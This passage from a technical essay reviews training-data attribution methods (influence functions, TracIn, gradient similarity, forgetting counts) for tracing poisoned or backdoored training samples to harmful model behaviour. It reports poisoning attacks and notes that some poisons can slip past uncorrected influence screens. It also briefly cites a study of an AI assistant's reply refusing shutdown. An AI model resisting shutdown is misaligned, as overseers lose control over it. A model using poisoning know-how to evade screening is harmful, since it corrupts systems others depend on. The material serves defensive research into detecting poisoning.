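One response is to accept the single run as the thing to explain. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish the effect of a sample on one specific model, with the starting weights and data order fixed, from its average effect on newly trained models. For any prediction $\hat f$ of the outcome $f$, the expected squared error is

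$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term, but the second comes from the randomness of training, and knowing more about the data does not remove it. For a specific model, the second term is zero by definition because nothing random is left. Ilyas and Engstrom add that prediction still requires a smooth training procedure, in which doubling a small change to a sample's weight roughly doubles the change in the outcome. Many standard procedures are not smooth.

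An investigator may well want to know the sample's effect on the specific model that misbehaved. But suppose the bad answer disappears when the investigator retrains without the suspicious sample, and also when they retrain without a random harmless one. The leave-one-out effect is real for that run, but it gives no grounds for blaming the supplier of the suspicious sample. For a fair test, the investigator would remove several harmless samples, one at a time under the same seed, and check whether removing the suspicious one has an unusually large effect.

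### Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) gave an early demonstration of how much random initialisation matters when scoring samples. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 images from MNIST, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800 images from a similar collection called CoMNIST. For each of 200 test images, they computed a leave-one-out score for every training image. They then changed only the random initialisation, recomputed the scores and correlated the two lists.

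The average correlation was 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. Changing only the data order gave 0.112 and 0.004. For the letters, about 12% of the top tenth of training images under one initialisation were also in the top tenth under another, compared with the 10% expected by chance. More recent estimation methods show the same problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found correlations of at most 0.09 between rankings of training blocks across seeds and other settings.

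Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out cannot be the gold standard for judging scores that need less computation. Removing a sample first used in training at step $k$ changes every later state of the network, so the final difference is not that sample's contribution alone. They proposed averaging each score over many models with different initialisations and data orders, and tested this by comparing averages over one set of 20 models with averages over another 20. The correlation for leave-one-out rose to 0.595 for the digits but was still 0.007 for the letters. The correlation for TracIn, a score that adds up a sample's estimated effects at saved points during training, was about 0.94 on both.

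They then planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to 100 training images of one class and giving them the other class's label. They trained 20 models on the poisoned data and checked whether the averaged scores ranked the poisoned training images as more influential than clean ones on test images with the trigger. Scores varied widely between individual models. On MNIST, the averaged scores from every method ranked the poisoned images higher. On CoMNIST, only those from Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn did. Grad-Cos measures how closely the gradients of a training sample and a test sample point in the same direction. The methods that failed on CoMNIST were influence functions, representer point selection and Grad-Dot, which makes the same comparison as Grad-Cos without adjusting for the gradients' lengths.

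This is evidence that some scores can find a poison set, but not that they accurately measure one sample's damage. The test averages over all 100 poisoned images, and with that many in place, removing any one of them might leave the backdoor almost intact. A stable score can also be inaccurate. Averaged representer point scores had a correlation of 0.943 between the two sets of models on CoMNIST but still failed to find the backdoor.

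### An effect with a distribution

Nguyen, Seo and Oh later treated the leave-one-out effect of a training sample on a test sample as a random quantity, with a mean and a variance over training runs, in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). They argue that averaging, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed, is not enough, because the mean is only trustworthy if the variance is small enough.

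Nguyen and colleagues used very small training sets, of 150 digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they could examine every pair of training and test images. For each pair they computed a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the sample had no average effect. With different initialisations, the mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. When only the composition of the batches varied, it fell to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.487 for the photographs. Larger networks gave higher p-values. A few pairs still showed a clear effect in most of the experiments, and the researchers recommend relying on attribution only for those.

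Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, they describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and compared the actual effects of removing single samples with effects estimated without retraining. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds. Removing a sample therefore had a real effect, at least in this small problem, but 20 runs would not have been enough to see it clearly.

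Their definition of a sample's influence compares two whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{dist}}(z)=\Delta\Big(\text{distribution of }\phi(A(T,\xi)),\ \text{distribution of }\phi(A(T\setminus\{z\},\xi))\Big)$$

The function $\Delta$ can be the difference in means, which gives the average leave-one-out effect. It can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice can change which sample ranks as most influential. In a toy regression, the sample with the largest Wasserstein influence had only a modest effect on the average prediction, but removing it made the predictions much more variable from run to run.

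The harm from bad data can also vary widely between training runs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped, using three additional seeds. One run lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed entirely. This is far more bad data than a single sample, but it shows that a mean might convey little about the range of outcomes. I wouldn't suggest one choice of $\Delta$ for every case, but for estimating risk, the change in the probability of a serious failure is often more relevant than the change in the average.

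Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise in retraining when subsets of the training data are removed. They divided the variance due to training randomness by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and, for two language models, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. Averaging results over $R$ seeds divides the ratio by $R$. At 3.43, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the results of single retrainings, and 0.77 with averages over five. Removing one sample usually changes the outcome far less than removing a subset, while the noise stays about the same, so the ratio for single samples should be much higher.

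### When the noise exceeds the effect

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs on the same data. With $R$ independent runs with the sample and $R$ without it, the standard error of the average leave-one-out effect is

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

The true damage $D$ is twice the standard error when $R = 8\sigma^2/D^2$. The poisoning sample lowered the hypothetical comment filter's clean accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. If that accuracy varied between runs by 0.26 points, like that of Summers and Dinneen's classifier, confirming the loss would take about 1,350 runs with the sample and as many without. The sample also raised the attack success rate by 88 points. Even if that rate varied by 10 points between runs, one run of each kind would make the damage obvious.

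Pairing the runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. To measure the effect of a change to a training procedure, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends averaging the differences over paired seeds and reporting a confidence interval. If outcomes in paired runs have a correlation of $r$, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-r}$. This helps little when runs diverge completely, as they often do from random starting weights, but it could help considerably in a stable fine-tuning run.

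When the noise is larger than the effect, a leave-one-out score from one pair of runs may have the wrong sign. If the true damage is half of $\sigma$ and the noise follows a normal distribution, a harmful sample will appear helpful in about 36% of independent pairs. Ranking many samples makes this worse. Among 6,000 samples with no effect at all, the highest score would typically be between three and four standard deviations above the average, and a defender who investigated that sample would be responding only to training noise.

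A small or uncertain result can put an upper bound on the sample's average damage, even though it doesn't show that the sample is harmless. Suppose an attack success rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, and its average is the same over 20 runs with the sample and 20 without. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so average damage much above 3 points is unlikely, given the rest of the training data. That may be precise enough to tell whether the sample installs a backdoor by itself, but it is far too imprecise to rank samples that each add a tenth of a point.

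## Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the trained model alone. It calculates how the model would respond to a small reduction in a sample's weight, then extrapolates to removing the sample entirely. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the technique from statistics to modern machine learning.

### Derivation

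Suppose the sample $z$ gets an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, so that training now looks for

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\big[L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\big]$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the model the developer already has, with parameters $\hat\theta$. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the sample's share of the average loss, which leaves the model trained without it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

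$$\nabla L\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell\big(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)=0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. Removing the sample changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the parameters should move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the outcome function $\phi$ turns this into an estimate of damage:

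$$D_{\text{IF}}(z)=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

As before, a positive value means that the sample made the outcome worse. The sample's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and the outcome's gradient gives the directions that do harm. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, the other samples constrain the parameters, so the same push moves them much less than it would where the loss is nearly flat.

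Koh and Liang studied a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s. Some scores that take less compute still omit the Hessian.

The derivation rests on three assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, since otherwise the gradient is not zero and retraining would change the model even with the sample left in. The Hessian must be invertible, which fails if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the slope of the loss. The change must be small, because the derivative describes an infinitesimal change in the sample's weight, while removing the sample changes its weight by $1/n$. A strictly convex loss usually has an invertible Hessian, but neural networks do not have strictly convex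 losses.

### The regression example again

For the regression line with the poisoning sample $(4,-4)$, the influence function gives the same first-order estimate as the previous section. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian of the summed loss is $1+4+9+16=30$. (Using the average loss gives the same estimate, because its Hessian is a quarter as large and the result is multiplied by $1/n=1/4$.) The poisoning sample's gradient is $4\times3.733=14.93$, so the estimated rise in slope from removing it is $14.93/30=0.498$, while the actual rise is 1.067.

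The prediction is too small because 16 of the 30 units of curvature come from the poisoning sample and disappear when it is removed. The other three points contribute only 14, and dividing by that instead gives the exact value, $14.93/14=1.067$. Dividing the prediction by one minus the sample's leverage, as before, gives the same result.

The estimate of damage looks much better than the estimate of the slope, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. For the squared error at the test point $(2,2)$, the formula gives 4.25 against a true damage of 4.55. The predicted change in slope is too small, while following the squared error along a straight line exaggerates how far it falls. With the exact change in slope, the straight line would give 9.10, which is twice the true damage and more than the poisoned model's entire squared error at that point. Computing the squared error at the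 predicted slope is safer. It gives a damage estimate of 3.26 for the uncorrected slope and 4.55 for the corrected one.

### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang first checked the estimates against retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters, whose training was unfinished, the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

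Koh and Liang also studied poisoned training images. They trained a classifier on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. For each of the 591 test photographs it classified correctly, they looked for an invisible alteration to a single training photograph that would make the retrained model misclassify that test photograph. They succeeded for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two training photographs was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one. So one sample can decide a prediction, even when a person would see nothing wrong with the sample. But they retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression, and they expected such attacks to be harder with more training data.

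Koh and Liang also give a medical example, which is closer to what an investigator might face. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not returned. Only four children remained, three of whom had returned, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such error, the influence scores of these four were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The scores identified the three who had returned as harmful and the fourth as helpful. The size of the model's coefficient for being a child did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients.

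### Hessians too large to write down

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming this matrix because the damage formula only needs the product $v=H^{-1}\nabla\phi$, which is the same for every training sample. Once $v$ is known, scoring a sample only requires computing its gradient and taking the dot product with $v$.

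Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require storing the matrix. The LiSSA algorithm uses these products to approximate $v$. It starts from a guess, then repeatedly multiplies the guess by a Hessian estimated from a small batch of samples and adjusts the guess according to the result. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of rounds.

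The Hessian $H$ also needs changing for neural networks. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), modern networks usually stop training at parameters where $H$ is singular or indefinite, meaning that the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and the original formula is then undefined. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values and, for the usual losses, has no downward curvature. Damping then adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so that $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. Damping also limits how far the estimated parameters can move, so the choice of $\lambda$ affects the scores.

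EK-FAC makes the calculation feasible for large language models. It treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its share of the Hessian would still have a trillion entries. Because each weight connects one input to one output, EK-FAC can approximate this share using two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Combining these matrices gives a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from the data, whereas the older method, K-FAC, infers it from the two matrices. Inverting the Hessian then means dividing by the measured curvature plus $\lambda$ along each direction.

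*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. The estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's and took far less time. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC should be considerably more accurate in large models, but their calculation assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions.

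Grosse and colleagues asked which pretraining text contributed to a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top results merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a passage from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. But they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they left out the model's attention layers. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so even the top-ranked text may account for only a small share.

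### Are the estimates fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on a wider range of networks. They began with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more like a bowl, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell as they widened the network, from 0.82 with 8 units to 0.56 with 50, and as they made it deeper.

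Influence estimates were less accurate for larger image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in the small network that Koh and Liang had used and 0.24 in a 50-layer one. Even in the small network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and they were much lower for training images with modest scores than for those with the highest scores. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

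The low correlation on ImageNet may be due as much to the retraining as to the influence estimates. Basu and colleagues trained the finished model for two more passes without the sample, rather than retraining from scratch. When they ran two more passes with every sample included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph among 1.2 million. A low correlation with such a noisy reference is weak evidence about the accuracy of the influence function.

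Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They suggest the earlier finding came from a lack of statistical testing. But on larger image datasets they too saw the accuracy of the estimates fall sharply as networks grew, and found a significant correlation only in a small network. The loss also jumped during retraining, a sign that the model had left its original minimum. If it had, the comparison no longer meets the influence function's assumptions. They also show two networks with the same rank correlation of 0.85, where one network's estimates match the true changes in loss and the other's deviate considerably. A good rank correlation is therefore not enough for an evaluator who needs to know the size of the damage.

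The most influential reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), accepts that influence functions often fail to predict retraining and examines why. It splits the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors from using a straight-line approximation and from solving for $v$ inexactly. The other three arise because retraining differs from what the influence function estimates. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence function starts from the trained ones. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters, but nothing does the same for a retrained model. If the original training stopped early, retraining can change the model simply by training for longer. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every type of neural network the paper tested. In logistic regression, all five parts were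 small.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the trained parameters, finished or not, and $u_\theta(x)$ the network's raw outputs for an input $x$. To remove a sample $z$, the PBRF looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(u_\theta(x_i),\,u_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

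$D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the outputs for training sample $i$ have moved, and is zero if they have not moved. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last term penalises distance from the trained parameters. Together, the terms remove what the existing model learned from $z$ while changing as little else as possible.

Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with three references on handwritten digits, removing 20 random training images one at a time. The table gives the correlations for changes in test loss.

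| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the sample | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Some of the rank correlations with the PBRF were lower, such as 0.52 for LeNet, and 20 removals is a small sample. Still, the contrast with retraining is too large to attribute to chance.

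Researchers have largely accepted this account. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining.

Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can find mislabelled samples, which makes it useful for screening. It is weaker support for the claim that a model would have behaved better without a supplier's sample, because that claim is about retraining the model without the sample. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC only against the PBRF, and say that they do not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network. If a sample does its damage by helping to trigger one,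 its influence score could be badly wrong.

### Rescaled influence functions

Dividing by one minus the leverage corrected the regression example, and the same idea works in some larger models. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, start from the Newton step, which subtracts the sample's own curvature before inverting the Hessian:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\Big(H-\frac{1}{n}\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

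In the regression example, this is the step from 30 to 14. The rescaled influence function of a single sample is exactly this Newton step. For logistic regression, it equals the ordinary influence estimate divided by $1-h$, where

$$h=p(1-p)\,x^\top (nH)^{-1}x$$

Here $h$ is a generalised leverage and $p$ is the model's predicted probability for the sample. Computing $h$ takes very little extra computation. The correction is exact in linear regression but only approximate in logistic regression, where the curvature depends on the parameters.

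The correction always enlarges the estimate, and it matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its number of samples. In the regression example, it multiplies the estimate for the poisoning sample by 2.14 and the one for the clean point $(1,1)$ by only 1.03. If every sample had about the same leverage, the uncorrected scores would be too low but would still rank the samples correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this explains the common observation that influence functions tend to underestimate effects but rank them well.

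They tested the correction with logistic regression on six datasets: environmental sounds, cats and dogs, cars and trucks, dogs and fish, spam, and film reviews. These had between 1,600 and 40,000 training samples and between 512 and 3,294 features. In most tests they removed groups of samples, from 0.1% to 5% of the training data, and compared the predicted effects with those measured by refitting the model. The rescaled estimates were close to the measured effects in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. For cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also ranked the groups incorrectly. The two estimates agreed when samples far outnumbered features or when the penalty on large weights was strong.

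The test most relevant to a single poisoning sample used the car and truck photographs. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a random test photograph to the training data with the wrong label and trained the model. They then predicted how much removing the photograph would change the model's score for it, and compared this with the change after a full refit. Over many such photographs, the rescaled predictions followed the true effects much more closely than the ordinary ones, which tended to be too low.

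As in the regression example, the sample pulls the fit towards itself, which reduces the error that the influence function uses. Some poisons can therefore escape a screen that uses the uncorrected score. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not regard their correction as a secure general defence either. They tested it only on logistic regression, and it still requires the inverse Hessian, so very large models would need further approximations.

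### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with one test image that a poisoned model gets wrong, as an investigator would. They poisoned image classifiers with a visible patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, or Witches' Brew, an attack that alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct. The poison sets contained 125 to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

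Ordinary influence scores, computed with EK-FAC, did poorly. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, they flagged all 500 poisoned images, but only 2.9% of the flagged images were poisoned, which implies that roughly a third of the dataset was flagged. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, they flagged only 17.4% of the poisoned images. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in only three of the six combinations of attack and dataset.

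Li and colleagues point out that the poison set as a whole may clearly shift the model while the effect of any one sample remains ambiguous, so even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out score could be low. The false alarms probably have another cause. Clean images of the attacker's target class also make the model more likely to predict that class, and can score highly for that reason alone.

Their method looks at how each score changes when the test image changes. Let $s(z,t)$ be the influence estimate for a training image $z$, with the target loss on the test image $t$ as the outcome, so that a high value means $z$ supports the wrong answer. A transformation $g_j$ gives the test image a random label and also blurs, rotates or otherwise alters it. The change of score is

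$$\Delta_j(z)=s\big(z,g_j(t)\big)-s(z,t)$$

The score fell under every transformation for poisoned images but showed no consistent trend for clean ones. The method flags an image if its score falls by more than a set threshold under nearly all the transformations. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. Precision also improved, for example from 3.2% with the ordinary scores to 37.3% for the visible patch on CIFAR-100, although most of the flagged images were still clean.

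The change of score measures how much a training image's estimated influence depends on the test image's label. It is useful for tracing a particular error, but it does not estimate how much the attack success rate would fall if the training image were removed. A training image that made many answers slightly worse could have a small change of score and still do more damage overall than one with a large change.

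The results for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 suggest that the damage was spread very unevenly across the poisoned images. Delta-Influence flagged only 19.4% of them, about 97 of 500, yet retraining without everything it had flagged reduced the attack success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues removed only the other roughly 403 poisoned images, the rate stayed at 100%. The flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images (a precision of 3.3%), and removing those may have helped lower the success rate. But the 97 flagged poisoned images were evidently enough to sustain the attack without the other 403.

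## Scores taken from gradients and the course of training

An influence function uses only the finished model and assumes that training reached a minimum. A developer who saved intermediate models has more direct evidence, and can estimate whether a sample made the harmful behaviour more likely each time it appeared in a batch and changed the parameters. These scores do not need an inverse Hessian, which makes them practical for large models. But a sample may score highly just because it resembles the harmful behaviour, even if it did not help cause it.

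### TracIn

The best-known of these scores is TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020). In its ideal form, it adds up how far the loss on a test sample $z'$ fell at every training step that used the training sample $z$. If each step used a single sample, the scores of all the training samples would add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$ during training.

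Real steps use batches, and nobody knows during training which test sample will matter later. The practical version therefore relies on checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals. A small step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, which lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Summing over checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ gives

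$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z',\theta_i)$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ tends to lower the loss on $z'$. This indicates damage if $z'$ is labeled with the answer the poisoner wants. If $z'$ is labeled with the correct answer, a negative score indicates damage.

As an example, a crude comment filter has two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. It computes $\theta_1$ times the number of insults plus $\theta_2$ times the number of trigger phrases, and should output 1 for abusive comments and 0 for harmless ones. The loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is the error times the input. The poisoning sample has one insult, one trigger phrase and the label "harmless". A clean sample has one insult and the label "abusive". The test comment has two insults and one trigger phrase, and we give it the poisoner's label,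 "harmless". The learning rate is 0.1.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (0.5, 0) | (0.7, −0.6) |
| Gradient of the poisoning sample | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Gradient of the clean sample | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) |
| Gradient of the test comment | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Poisoning sample's contribution | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| Clean sample's contribution | −0.100 | −0.048 |

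The poisoning sample scores 0.174 in total and the clean sample −0.148, so both signs are right. The sizes are also roughly right, at least for one step. A step on the poisoning sample from the first checkpoint would lower the test loss by 0.139, close to the estimated 0.150. In a digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in loss over single steps.

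The leave-one-out effect includes the changes that removing a sample makes to every later step of training, so TracIn doesn't estimate it, however accurate it is over single steps. If a training set contains two copies of a poisoning sample, removing one may change almost nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, while TracIn can give both a high score. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the copies together are influential. TracIn therefore suits an investigator who wants to find everything that pushed the model towards an answer, but its scores don't show that the model would have behaved better without one particular copy.

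Using checkpoints also changes what the score means. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, a step-by-step record gives identical samples different scores if they appeared in different batches. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, and it can even score a sample that the model never trained on. It therefore estimates what a sample would have done if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. This is useful for screening new data, but it is not a record of what happened during training.

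Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on mislabelled data. They gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 a wrong label and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. But when the training and test samples are the same, the dot product is the squared length of the gradient, so the test shows that mislabelled images have large gradients and doesn't measure harm to any other prediction.

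### Why large gradients dominate

At the second checkpoint in the example, the clean sample's contribution is twice the poisoning sample's. By then the filter has nearly learned the poisoning sample, whose gradient has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier length. Using only that checkpoint would underestimate the poisoning sample's effect. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that using only the last checkpoint is still common because it saves computation.

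The same thing happens in classifiers and language models. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to a sample's label. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, as

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a sample the model is unsure of and 0.001 for one it predicts with 99.9% confidence. All else being equal, the confident sample's score is 500 times smaller.

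Gradient-based scores tend to underrate samples with low loss, which is a problem for detecting poisoning because backdoor samples are often easy to learn. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it with a deliberately easy example. They trained networks to tell 10,000 photographs of frogs and planes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane". Networks trained without the zeros gave close to random answers for new zeros, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as a plane. Yet none of the four standard scores they tried, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential samples. The losses on the zeros were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those on the photographs.

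Their remedy, renormalised influence, divides each gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, it gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z',\theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla\ell(z',\theta_i)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the comment filter, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the poisoning sample and the test comment is 0.949 at both checkpoints, so the second checkpoint no longer counts for less than the first.

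The improvement can be large. In one experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a language model to classify film reviews, using 67,349 clean samples and 50 poisoning samples aimed at a single review. They measured each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoning sample ranks above every clean one and close to 0.001 here for a random order. Over eight target reviews, GAS averaged between 0.985 and 1, TracIn ranged from 0.009 to 0.628, and influence functions never exceeded 0.007.

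Dividing by the gradient's length makes GAS better at finding the poison set, but it removes the only part of the score that reflects how far a sample moves the model. GAS therefore can't estimate how much damage each poisoning sample does. Two samples whose gradients point the same way get the same score even if one has a hundred times the effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients do have large influence. The small gradient of a well-learned poisoning sample isn't entirely misleading either, since one more sample may add very little to a backdoor the model has already learned.

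In language models, averaging over tokens dilutes the signal further. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, each taught by 50 documents, and checked how many of those documents ranked in the top 50 for a question about the fact. In one test that also included distracting documents, the plain dot product placed only 1% of the fact's documents in the top 50. Removing the $1-p$ factor raised this to 35%, and then counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. A plain gradient score might miss a poisoning sample for the same reason if its harmful content is a few words in a long answer.

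### Forgetting events

Another record of training needs no gradients at all. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a change from classifying a training sample correctly to classifying it incorrectly. If $a_t(z)$ is 1 when the model gets $z$ right at the $t$-th check and 0 otherwise, the count is

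$$F(z)=\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[a_t(z)=1\ \text{and}\ a_{t+1}(z)=0\big]$$

Each sample is checked only when it comes up in a batch, because checking every sample after every step would take too long, so some forgetting events may be missed. A sample that the model gets wrong, right, wrong, right, right in successive checks has one forgetting event, at the third check.

Forgetting counts are far more stable than leave-one-out scores. On CIFAR-10, counts from different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, and about 31% of the training images were not forgotten under any of five seeds. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the images random labels, the most forgotten images were the mislabelled ones. But the count uses no test sample or outcome function, so it measures how hard a sample is to retain, not how the sample affects the model's behaviour.

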